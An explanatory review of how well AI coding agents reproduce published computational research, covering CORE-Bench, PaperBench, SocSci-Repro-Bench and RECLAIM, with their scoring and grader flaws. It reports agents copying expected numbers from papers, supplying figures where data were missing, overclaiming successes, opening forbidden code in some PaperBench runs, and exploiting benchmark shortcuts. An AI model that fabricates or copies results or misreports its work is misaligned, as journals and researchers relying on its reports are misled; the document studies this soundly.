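# Can AI agents reliably reproduce published computational research?

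## What reproducing a paper involves and how agents are scored

Computational reproduction means obtaining a study's published results again from its own data and code. It is the most basic check on a computational finding, and some journals now do it before they accept an article. Most of the work is software repair, which takes skill and time but little originality. Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether AI agents can do this work. An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools, such as a command line, until it submits an answer. Reported success rates vary widely, partly because models have improved quickly and partly because researchers set agents different tasks and count success in different ways.

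### Rerunning, reimplementing and replicating

In a hypothetical study, two economists send text-message reminders to half of 2,000 adults enrolled in evening classes. They report that the reminders raised attendance by 4.2 percentage points and release the attendance records, a script in the statistical language R, and a page of instructions. Social scientists call these files a replication package.

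Computational reproduction means running the paper's script on its records and getting the same result, 4.2. Reimplementation means writing a new program for the same records from the paper's method section, without looking at the original script. Whoever does this must decide everything the paper leaves vague, such as whether a student who quits in the second week counts as absent for the rest of the term. Replication with new data means sending reminders to students at a different college and seeing whether attendance rises there too.

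A rerun can succeed even when the result is wrong. If the economists' script counts blank entries as attendance, it will still return 4.2 every time. Vilhuber and co-authors (2022), describing the American Economic Association's checks on its journals' articles, acknowledge that a package may be "reproducible, but wrong". A careful reimplementation would probably reveal the blank entries, but only new data can show whether reminders work on other students.

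Researchers have mostly tested agents on rerunning and reimplementing, the two tasks covered here. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) is an exception, requiring agents to replicate claims from the social and behavioural sciences without being given the new data. In machine learning, some papers fall between rerunning and reimplementing because their code is available but the trained model is not. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts papers into three tiers: Run (code, data and trained model all available), Retrain (no trained model) and Reimplement (no code).

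The vocabulary is unsettled. OpenAI's researchers say "replication" for the reimplementation that their benchmark PaperBench demands, while Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, calls the same job "independent reproducibility". Some economists also use "replication" for a fresh analysis of the old data. The confusion reaches the statistics: Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *CORE-Bench*, list Raff's failures in a table of papers that people could not reproduce with code and data available, although Raff deliberately read no authors' code. (They also count 82 failures where Raff reports 93.)

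### What breaks in a rerun

To rerun an analysis, an agent must first find the script that produces the result. Packages often hold dozens of files, and some lack one that the rerun needs. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) lists what stopped OpenAI's coding agent Codex on packages from 54 social science papers. One package held saved R objects but no script, and another lacked a data file that its script needed. Even when the script exists, an agent can miss it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stopped searching one folder too early and took its answer from an unrelated notebook built on a different dataset.

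Next, the agent has to install the software the code needs. Old code depends on old versions of packages, and package authors change or remove functions. One script in the social science set failed because it called a function that was removed in version 2 of pandas, a Python library for handling tables. Other scripts need Stata, a commercial statistics program that wasn't on the test machine. Installation can also use up the whole budget. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues saw agents try to install the same library repeatedly until they hit the spending limit, and a larger budget barely helped.

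File paths are a smaller problem, but a wrong one also stops a run. A script that reads data from a folder under C:/Users/ or from the author's Dropbox fails on another machine. Some scripts write to a folder that does not exist, and others work only inside RStudio, the editor the author used. A person who reads the error message can usually fix these problems in minutes.

Then the code has to run to the end. In one machine learning package, the program crashed because the folder's full path was longer than the 108 bytes that the operating system allows for a certain kind of connection. Several agents worked out the cause and changed a single setting. One of them computed the correct value but failed the task because it ran out of time before submitting the answer. In the runs that Nadgir and colleagues analysed, agents that responded to a crash with targeted repairs to the original code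 succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for agents that abandoned the code and wrote their own.

A finished run may print hundreds of numbers, only one of which is the answer. For a drug-sensitivity paper, agents calculated four benchmark values correctly but reported the wrong one. Such errors are harder to notice than a crash because the output is a plausible number from the right study. Nadgir and colleagues traced 56 failures to their causes, and the largest group, 18, involved a wrong quantity or a wrong computation. Another 14 were timeouts in which the agent kept trying repairs that did not work.

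The last step is to compare the reproduced number with the published one, which requires deciding how close they must be. If an analysis involves chance, the same code gives different answers from run to run. Alizadeh and colleagues ran one package three times and got 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. They excluded such results from their test, but Siegel and colleagues kept them, ran each paper's code three times by hand, and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall. Three runs give a poor estimate of that range. For the three values above, the standard formula gives roughly 2.2 to 2.5, which is wide enough to accept some wrong answers. The comparison is essential at any tolerance, because repaired code can run without errors and compute something else. Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026), in *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social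 Science*, count a repair as successful only if the outputs match the originals.

### How people fare, and what checking costs

Human experts are an imperfect benchmark for agents because they also fail to reproduce some papers. Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to implement the methods of 255 machine learning papers without looking at the original code, and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). The standard was fairly lenient. Raff required the new code to confirm at least 75% of a paper's claims, and accepted a 300-fold speed-up where the paper had reported 700-fold. Raff was much more likely to succeed with papers that took fewer readings to understand, and with those whose authors answered questions by email. Whether the original code had been released made no significant difference. The results reflect one researcher's skills and interests, so they don't give a failure rate for the field, but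 they show that a competent researcher working over several years can fail on more than a third of papers.

Reruns succeed more often if somebody repairs the code. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research*, found that independent researchers with the original data and code could reproduce published results 85% of the time. Shah and colleagues cite a finding that about 74% of R scripts in public archives failed to run in a clean environment. The samples differ, so comparing these figures doesn't show exactly how much repair helps, but a result may still be recoverable when its script fails at first.

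In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) cite an average reproducibility cost of about $365 per study across ten leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for data editing at the American Economic Association (AEA). The lower figure comes from *The Economics of Research Reproducibility*, where Colliard, Hurlin and Pérignon (2022) present it as an estimate of what the highest level of reproducibility could cost per paper, so it is a rough guide to current spending. Undergraduates do almost all of the AEA's checks after about 20 hours of training, according to the AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA Data Editing*. The association verified more than 1,000 articles in its first two years of checking. Time is the scarcer resource in harder cases. In a small experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, five of 25 unaided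 attempts hit a three-hour limit, and unaided sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with an agent.

Savings of this kind are one reason to want agents that can reproduce papers, but researchers disagree about whether reproduction is also a step towards automated science. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, argued that automated science was not within reach and that AI would do more good on bounded tasks such as checking reproducibility. They were responding to the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI had just presented as a system for fully automatic discovery. Others see reproduction as an early stage of automated science. Salunkhe and colleagues note that people discuss it as a prerequisite for the original research that a self-improving AI system would conduct, and that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI already have agents run experiments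 but judge for themselves which results to trust. The two views overlap, since Kapoor and Narayanan also co-wrote the CORE-Bench paper, which describes reproduction as a necessary step towards agents that do novel research. The main disagreement is over how much an agent's success at reproducing papers shows about its ability to do new research. Somebody who reproduces a paper has a published number to aim at, whereas in new research nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so an agent's skill at reaching known targets may be weak evidence of its judgement without one.

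### Scores and graders

Test results always reflect both a language model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and limits. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are scaffolds built for programming in general, while CORE-Agent was made for reruns by the Princeton group behind CORE-Bench. The choice of scaffold can change a model's score greatly. On the same 39 papers, Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex CLI and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced all 39 papers with CORE-Agent, so GPT-5.4's lower score there doesn't simply reflect a bad scaffold. Researchers can hold the scaffold fixed to see what the model contributes. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) does this by running Claude Code with three different models.

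An agent's score also depends on whether it is counted by result or by paper. Task-level accuracy is the share of single results that an agent reproduces, and paper-level accuracy is the share of papers for which it reproduces every tested result. Alizadeh and colleagues tested 221 results from 54 papers, about four per paper, and Claude Code scored 93.4% by task and 78.0% by paper. Most of this gap arises because a paper counts only if all its tested results are reproduced. If errors were independent, the chance of getting four results right would be 0.934 to the fourth power, or 76%. Sources define "task" differently. In CORE-Bench, one task covers all the questions about a paper and counts only if every answer is correct, so its task accuracy is a paper-level figure as defined here.

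All-or-nothing counting suits reruns, where a number either matches or does not. A reimplementation can go wrong late, after weeks' worth of correct work, so researchers often prefer a rubric score, which is the weighted share of listed requirements that an attempt meets. For the evening-class study, a rubric might give 30 points for preparing the records correctly, 40 for using the right statistical model and 30 for reaching the published figure of 4.2. An agent that met all but the last requirement would score 70% without reproducing the study, so a rubric score of 70% means something very different from a paper-level accuracy of 70%.

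*ReplicatorBench* has 3,128 checkpoints for 39 test cases, or about 80 each. Because rubrics are long and expert time is expensive, many benchmarks rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades attempts in place of a human expert. Salunkhe and colleagues instruct their judge to treat the agent's report as unverified, trace every reported number to the run that produced it, and recompute values from the saved outputs where the record is unclear. Human graders then scored the same runs without seeing the judge's marks. On whether a paper had been reproduced, the judge and the humans agreed at an F1 of 0.82. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that the humans also passed with the share of the humans' passes that the judge also passed. If both shares were 0.82, the humans would have rejected 18 of every 100 attempts that the judge accepted. That level of agreement is tolerable for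 comparing agents across many papers but gives only weak support for a verdict on any one paper.

### Three meanings of "reliably"

Accuracy figures measure how often an agent succeeds, but someone using it on a particular paper will also care whether a second run would give the same outcome. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this consistency separately from accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task several times, take the share of successes p, compute (2p − 1)², and average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and an even split scores 0. An agent with 80% accuracy could fail on the same fifth of papers every time or fail at random, and users can learn to work around only the first kind of failure. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues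 found that consistency and related qualities had improved much less than accuracy. In a small sample of reruns, however, Nadgir and colleagues found that the more accurate agents were also more consistent.

Reliability can also mean that the agent reports truthfully when reproduction fails. This may matter most to a journal, because an honest failure only leads to a second look, while a false success goes into the record. So far, agents' stated confidence has been a poor guide to whether they succeeded. The agents that Nadgir and colleagues questioned after each run reported an average confidence of 32.1% but succeeded 93% of the time, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing. Alizadeh and colleagues tested honesty more directly, using ten tasks that lacked the necessary data, so the correct answer was "No Data". Claude Code answered all ten correctly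 in each of three runs when it had only the replication package. When the researchers added the published paper, it answered only 19 of 30 attempts correctly (63.3%), because it tended to copy the expected number from the paper. Having the paper made it slightly more accurate on the tasks that could be reproduced.

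## Benchmarks that supply the authors' code

In September 2024, Siegel and colleagues released CORE-Bench, one of the first tests of whether agents can rerun a paper's code from start to finish. They took its papers from CodeOcean, a website where researchers deposit code together with the software environment it needs. They looked for papers whose code was likely to work, because checking a hundred arbitrary papers by hand would have taken too long. They chose 90 from 5,090 CodeOcean packages, covering computer science, medicine and the social sciences, and used half for developing agents and half for testing them. Each package had to use Python or R, include a README file, run in under 45 minutes from a fairly simple command, and give much the same results every time. The team also reran each one on its own machines before accepting it. Failures are therefore rarely the authors' fault,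 but because the packages were known to work, success on them is little evidence of how an agent would cope with a broken one.

Each paper has three difficulty levels, with the same questions at each. At the easy level, the agent receives the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it. At the medium level, it receives a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for rebuilding the software environment, and has to use it to run the code. At the hard level, it has only the code, the data and the README, so it must install the software and work out the right command itself.

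The best agent in 2024 was CORE-Agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o. It solved 60.00% of the easy tasks, 57.78% of the medium ones and 21.48% of the hard ones. The hard score is an average over three runs, with 29 successes in 135 attempts. Later accounts give other figures for the hard score. Alizadeh and colleagues cite 19%, while Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues give 22.2% on the project's website, *CORE*. Ten successes in a single run of 45 tasks would produce 22.2%. The low score on the easy level came partly from trouble with images. The agent got 88% of the easy questions right when the answer was in text, but 59% when it had to read a figure.

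In *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that experts collectively spend millions of hours a year reproducing papers. They preferred bounded tasks like this to automated science, and were cautiously optimistic about automating the work because they had improved their agent so quickly. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, solved only 6.67% of the hard tasks. In a few days they turned it into CORE-Agent by adding a check on the format of its answers and hints, such as to install the required packages before running anything, which tripled its score. They concluded that an agent's generality might matter less to its economic value than people assumed, since programmers could adapt a general agent to a useful job in days. Fifteen months later, a general-purpose coding tool scored higher than their specialised agent.

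### Declared solved

For most of 2025, scores on the hard level rose slowly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), from a Princeton-led project that compares models under common conditions, reports 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.7% for GPT-5, both with the CORE-Agent scaffold. The highest score before December was 51%, for Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 42% when the Princeton group tested it with the same scaffold.

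The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, got 78%, and noticed that the grader was marking some correct answers wrong. Where a paper's code gave exactly the same number in all three of the team's own runs, the grader accepted only that number, so a difference in the last decimal place counted as an error. Other questions had more than one reasonable reading. After three days of checking, the team accepted eight answers that the automatic grader had rejected and removed one task, whose dataset was no longer online. The score rose to 95%, with two failures left, and Kapoor announced the result in December 2025 in a note titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

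About a third of the rise from 42% to 95% therefore came from better grading. Only the winning run on the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, has a hand-checked score. CORE-Agent may have lost points to the same grading errors, so the fair comparison between the two scaffolds is 42% against 78%. The winning run cost $87 in model fees, or about $2 a paper.

Kapoor warned that real papers could be harder than the benchmark. It includes only code that runs in under 45 minutes, and its questions cover selected results, so an agent can pass without reproducing the whole paper. The group planned to open a second, private set of papers and to try agents on large numbers of ordinary papers.

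### Faults that only strong agents exposed

Six months later, Nadgir and colleagues published a much closer inspection. They used a language model to search the best agents' logs for suspicious steps, then manually read the flagged cases and all the failures. They found 15 faulty tasks. One asked for the highest value on an axis, but the answer key gave the lowest, and four were impossible to solve. Twenty tasks, including four of the faulty ones, allowed shortcuts. In one, an agent could name the label of a blue line without running the analysis, because the plotting library assigns colours in a known order. In another, it could get the answer by counting rows in a file.

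Altogether, 31 of the original 45 tasks had some defect. Most of the defects went unnoticed in 2024 because agents at the time usually got stuck installing software, before they could find a shortcut or give a correct answer that the grader would reject. The team removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10 to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks.

The shortcuts cast doubt on the 95%, but scores stayed high without them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks, and several OpenAI agents, including GPT-5.3-Codex, solved 38 (97.4%). With only 39 tasks, a score of 38 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 87% to 99.5%.

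Nadgir and colleagues then tried 12 versions of Codex CLI on 19 tasks, mostly from fields that CORE-Bench had left out, chiefly engineering and physics. Scores ran from 84% to 100%, so the agents' skill was not confined to the original disciplines. However, the team dropped five tasks after inspecting cases that Codex CLI had failed, and a search that starts from failures is less likely to catch wrong answers that the grader accepted. Their statistical test would also have classed two agents as indistinguishable on this set even if their scores were 28 percentage points apart.

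### The same model in different scaffolds

The scores below, from Kapoor's note and from Nadgir and colleagues, show why the Princeton group gave up its original assumption that one scaffold could serve every model on its leaderboard. In the last column, the scaffold is Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's. Reasoning settings differ between some of the runs.

| Benchmark | Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own scaffold |
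|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 90% |
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92% |
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | GPT-5.4 | 51% | 95% |

Kapoor offered two possible explanations for the December jump. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed hints, which had helped weak models, may have hindered strong ones. The later results don't fit the second explanation well, since Opus 4.6 is stronger still and did best with CORE-Agent. On v1.1, after changes to the tasks and grading, Opus 4.5 scored 82% with CORE-Agent, only eight points below its score with Claude Code, so flaws in the old benchmark may have exaggerated the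 original gap.

GPT-5.4's failures are easier to trace in the logs. In CORE-Agent, the model took its answer from the image of a figure in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI, where it usually took the number from the code's text output. Answers read from figures were correct 93% of the time after a clean run, but only about half the time when the agent turned to a figure because it had given up on the authors' code. CORE-Agent's low score comes largely from wrong answers in this second group.

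Different scaffolds also fail on different papers. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, but the two disagreed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 answered every task correctly in at least one scaffold, as did GPT-5.4. A journal could run two scaffolds and have a person check only the disagreements, but it would miss any errors that both made.

Even updating a scaffold can change an agent's accuracy. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in one version of Codex CLI than in a later one. In the later version, the model issued a third fewer commands and wrote a quarter as much text. A journal that tests an agent once can't assume that the result still holds after the software updates.

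Agents don't reliably point out their doubtful answers. The Codex CLI agents reported 32% confidence while succeeding 93% of the time. They grew less confident as more of their commands failed, but the number of failed commands had no relation to whether the final answer was right. Commands routinely fail when an agent is repairing old code, so a low confidence rating mostly means that the installation was difficult.

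### Timing people with and without an agent

Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised study to measure how much time agents save a person who has to check a paper, which benchmarks where agents work alone can't show. Five evaluators attempted 20 papers in 50 sessions, half of them with Codex CLI running GPT-5.4 and half without any generative AI. Ten of the papers had won awards at machine learning conferences. The other ten were social science papers from a dataset compiled by the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research. Each session targeted a single published result.

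The team fitted a model of the logarithm of each session's length, adjusting for the difficulty of the paper and the speed of the person. The coefficient for working without the agent was 0.7485, and raising e to that power gives the ratio of 2.11. The coefficient's standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 1.6 to 2.8 for the ratio. The true ratio is probably higher than the estimate, because the three-hour limit cut short only unaided sessions. The agent did all the work after a person had started it in 19 of the 25 sessions that used it. Evaluators had to redirect it or answer its questions in the other six.

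All five evaluators co-wrote the study and knew when they had the agent's help, so they may have worked differently without meaning to. Award-winning papers may also have better code than most. More seriously, nobody checked whether the reproductions were correct. On 18 of the 20 papers, at least one session matched the published value, but the study doesn't compare accuracy with and without the agent. The agent also had the paper and the target value from the start. Its instructions were to genuinely reproduce the result by running the authors' code, but an agent that knows the expected number can stop too soon or, at worst, copy it.

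### Messier packages and hidden titles

Alizadeh and colleagues designed SocSci-Repro-Bench, also released in June 2026, to keep agents from knowing the answers in advance. Research assistants removed titles, authors' names and saved results from the packages, and the sandbox blocked web searches. The 54 papers cover political science, psychology, sociology and communication, and most come from general science journals such as *Nature* and *PNAS*. Their packages came from five repositories, and some used Stata. Packages on CodeOcean are generally tidier because authors have to specify the software environment when they submit.

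Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 62.1% by task and 35.8% by paper, while Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 93.4% and 78.0%. Claude Code's paper-level score is close to the 76% that independent errors would produce. The same calculation for Codex, 0.621 to the fourth power, gives only 15%, less than half its actual score, so its errors must have clustered in certain papers. Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of tasks, often because it couldn't get a package to run. One such problem can prevent it from answering several questions at once, which fits the clustering. When it did answer, it was wrong about a quarter of the time.

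These results are hard to reconcile with CORE-Bench v1.1, where GPT-5.3-Codex scored 97.4% and did better than Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. A CORE-Bench task covers all the questions about a paper, so the comparable figure from SocSci-Repro-Bench is 35.8% rather than 62.1%.

Differences in design could have contributed. On v1.1, agents had full access to the web and worked on one named paper at a time. Alizadeh and colleagues cut off the web, hid the papers' identities and asked the agents to work through batches of folders. They also gave Codex its own prompt, which told it to write a new script for each paper and to convert Stata code to R. Nadgir and colleagues found that rewriting code is riskier than making targeted repairs. But the prompt can't be the main cause, because Codex did even worse (47.2% of tasks) with the prompt written for Claude Code.

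In a second experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues ran both agents on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench, which have tidy packages. Both agents got everything right when titles and authors were visible. After the researchers removed the identifying details, Claude Code fully reproduced 81.0% of the papers and Codex 69.0%. On the messier packages of SocSci-Repro-Bench, Codex scored about another 30 points lower, and Claude Code only three points lower. If the set-up was otherwise the same, anonymity and untidy packages together account for most of Codex's fall.

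Alizadeh and colleagues take the drop as evidence that agents had been retrieving answers they could link to a known paper. That may be right, but editing a package can also break it. Codex answered every task before anonymisation and gave no answer to 16.7% afterwards, which broken file paths would also cause. Other evidence suggests that memory played little part in the main results. Claude Code could fully identify only 11% of the 54 papers from their anonymised files, and it did no worse on papers published after its training data ended.

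### Impossible tasks and unselected papers

A journal also needs an agent to recognise when a result can't be reproduced. The ten tasks with missing data test this, but only on a small scale. Giving Claude Code the paper cut its accuracy on them to 63%. In a further test, the agents had the paper and a prompt from a supposed principal investigator, who asked them to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the published ones. Claude Code then scored 70%, slightly better than with the paper alone, so most of its loss of accuracy seems to come from seeing the published numbers. Codex's score, however, fell from 90% with the paper alone to 60% with the prompt added.

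The same prompt raised Codex's accuracy over all tasks from 62.1% to 74.1% and left almost no questions unanswered. Pressure to match the paper apparently made Codex persist with broken code, but also made it supply numbers where none existed. A journal can avoid much of this by giving the agent the package and the questions, withholding the paper, and comparing the numbers itself. Claude Code would lose little under this approach, since it gained only about one percentage point overall from having the paper.

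Apart from those ten tasks, both benchmarks consist of results that people had already reproduced, and many published papers would not qualify. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams tried to reproduce 64 recent articles from one leading journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% from the authors' final dataset but only 28.4% from the raw data, because they often couldn't reconstruct how the authors had cleaned the data and chosen their sample. Scores can also be low when the code, data and trained models are all available. The best agent that Salunkhe and colleagues tested reproduced 41% of machine learning papers that had released all three.

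The largest run so far on unselected papers is in economics. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, applied an automated workflow to 4,452 replication packages from five journals. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.) The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles (78%), counting those in appendices. This figure is not comparable to the 85% success rate of independent researchers in economics and political science, because a single mismatch in an appendix table is enough for a flag, even if the main finding holds. A flag could also reflect a mistake by the workflow, so an editor would need someone to check the discrepancies before asking authors for a correction.

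## Benchmarks in which agents must rebuild the work

Without the original code, an agent has to decide any details the paper leaves vague. Scores published in 2026 for this harder task range from 0% to 93%, largely because researchers give credit for different things.

### How PaperBench scores an attempt

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 20 papers chosen from the spotlight and oral presentations at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). An agent received a paper and some clarifications from its authors, and had to write all the code from scratch. It could browse the web but was not allowed to open the authors' code or anyone else's replication. The OpenAI team found that agents had broken this rule in ten of 646 runs, and scored those runs zero. When an agent finished, the team ran its program again on a clean machine, which made it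 easier to spot results that the agent had typed in rather than computed.

Each paper has its own rubric, which the team wrote with one of the paper's authors over several weeks. Together the rubrics contain 8,316 requirements, each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. Some concern whether the code appears to implement a step correctly, some whether the step ran, and some whether the results match the paper's.

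The requirements form a tree. A judge passes or fails each of the lowest-level requirements. Each higher requirement's score is the weighted average of those directly below it, and the score at the top is the paper's score. If a rubric for the evening-class study gave the code a weight of 2, execution 1 and matching results 1, an attempt whose code looked right and ran, but produced a result of 1.1 points instead of 4.2, would score (2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 75%. Starace and colleagues included partial credit so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

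Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so the team used OpenAI's o3-mini as an LLM judge, which cost about $66 per attempt. They compared its verdicts on individual requirements with human grades for attempts at five papers, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.83.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average in the main test, 21.0%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Most of the models, including o1, often stopped well before the 12-hour limit, either saying they had finished or reporting a problem they couldn't solve. When o1 was not allowed to stop early and was told to work in small steps, its score rose to 24.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse under the same conditions.

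For comparison, the team recruited eight people who held or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. They made three attempts at each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. On three of the papers, that attempt reached 48 hours of work, and the average score was 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1 on the same papers. o1 led in the early hours, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the human attempts had overtaken it after 24 hours. Selecting the best of three attempts raises the human average, and the participants could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

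*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the human score of 41.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21%, but Claude's score covers all 20 papers and the human score covers only some of them. The fair comparison between people and a model in 2025 is 41.4% against 26.6%, since those two scores cover the same papers.

### What a score of 93 measures

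In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team listed its new model, Qwen3.8-Max, at 93.0 on PaperBench. According to a footnote, the model took the Code-Dev version, in which the judge reads the agent's code, nobody runs it, and only the code requirements count. The score is more than four times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the two scores measure different things.

The right 2025 score to compare against is therefore o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev, though the conditions still differ. The Qwen team averaged three runs of up to 12 hours in a scaffold that let the model stop at any point, and it used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. In the same table, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 90.5, Anthropic's Fable 5 scores 88.8 and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 80.3. Qwen's previous model scores 64.8, so the judge evidently doesn't give everything a high score. Models have clearly become much better at writing code that looks like a faithful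 implementation.

The 93% score on Code-Dev does not show whether the code would produce the published results. Starace and colleagues warned that nobody can fully judge code without running it, and they found only a weak correlation (0.48) between o1's scores on Code-Dev and the full benchmark. On the line they fitted to o1's scores, 93% on Code-Dev would correspond to about 47% on the full benchmark. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates a weak relationship far beyond o1.

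Many recent scores are code-only because of cost. Code-Dev needs no expensive graphics processors (GPUs) and cuts the cost of grading by about 85%. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) cites expense as its reason for using Code-Dev. It also uses a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, which had an F1 of 0.59 in OpenAI's own comparison of judges, versus 0.49 for random guessing. Scores from such a judge are hard to compare with anyone else's.

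Specialised scaffolds also do well on Code-Dev. *ReproAgent* (2026) reports 73.7 for a scaffold designed to turn papers into code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 73.5 for a rival, DeepCode. It compares these with 19.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenAI's basic scaffold. The gap of more than 50 points overstates what the scaffold adds, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an older model and the 19.8 is suspiciously close to its score on the full benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 80.3 with the basic scaffold, although under a different judge.

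Results on the full benchmark are much lower. Chen and colleagues gave agents 24 hours and one GPU per paper, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 29.45% overall, with scores on individual papers ranging from 1.5% to 57%. The best result, 33.73%, came from the team's own system, AiScientist, running the open-weight model GLM-5. In AiScientist, separate agents read the paper, plan, write code and run experiments, sharing their notes and logs through files. GLM-5 scored 22.58% in OpenAI's basic scaffold. Forcing it to keep working, which had helped o1 so much, barely changed its score (22.37%) and cost 11 times as much.

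Grading all 20 papers once cost about $832, which limited how often the team could repeat the test. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.5, and they would probably do better, but their Code-Dev scores don't show by how much. The risk of contamination is also growing, because the original code for almost all 20 papers is online, and Starace and colleagues expected that later models might have learned it in training.

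### Papers sorted by what their authors released

RECLAIM, from September 2026, uses one target number per paper instead of a rubric tree. Salunkhe and colleagues fixed these numbers in advance for 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, taking each from the experiment that needs the least compute while still supporting the paper's main claim. For a paper on adapting image models, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a standard set of pictures. The agent has to get within a stated tolerance of the target, using a GPU allowance that the team set to suit the experiment.

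The success rate fell as authors released less:

| Tier | What the authors released | Best agent | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% (14 of 34) |
| Retrain | Code and data | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% (9 of 33) |
| Reimplement | No code | Muse Spark 1.2 | 15% (5 of 33) |

Each agent tried each paper only once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 12% of the papers without code. Its drop from Run to Reimplement is too large for chance to explain, but the drop from Run to Retrain could be due to chance.

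These rates are weak evidence of how well the best agents would do. None of the four models tested was among the strongest available. The other two were Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7, and the team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. Stronger models would very likely raise all three rates, as they did on CORE-Bench, where the original code was also available.

The LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, traces each reported number to a run and checks that the run used the right data and experimental scale, but it does not repeat the experiment. The score drops to zero if the agent copied a number from the paper or hard-coded it in its program.

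Such checks are necessary because the agents often misjudged whether they had succeeded. They claimed 128 successes, but the judge confirmed 73 reproductions. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, and the judge confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the judge confirmed 27.

The most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 attempts, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. More than half of these attempts involved papers without code. In successful attempts that required rebuilding something, agents typically tested the rebuilt part against a figure in the paper before using much computing time on it. A person reimplementing a method would do the same, and it is easy to add an instruction to do so to a prompt.

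Agents also gave up early, much as o1 had in 2025. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their GPU allowance. On the papers with the largest allowance, agents used about 6% of it and succeeded once in 48 attempts, so a larger allowance alone would have changed little. In another 76 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment and still missed the target. Nobody on the team reproduced the papers by hand, so these misses could be due to the agent, different hardware, random variation or a fault in the paper.

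### The same papers with and without code

RECLAIM can't show exactly how much having the code helps, because each tier contains different papers. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks*, a preregistered psychology study, comes closer. It covers 16 articles from the 2025 volume of *Psychological Science*, all of which had passed the journal's own reproducibility check. Two agents analysed each article twice, first with only the manuscript and data, then with the authors' code as well. A target is a group of values that an article reports together, and it counts as reproduced only if every required value matches.

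| Agent | Data only | Data and code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39.5% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.3% | 69.9% |

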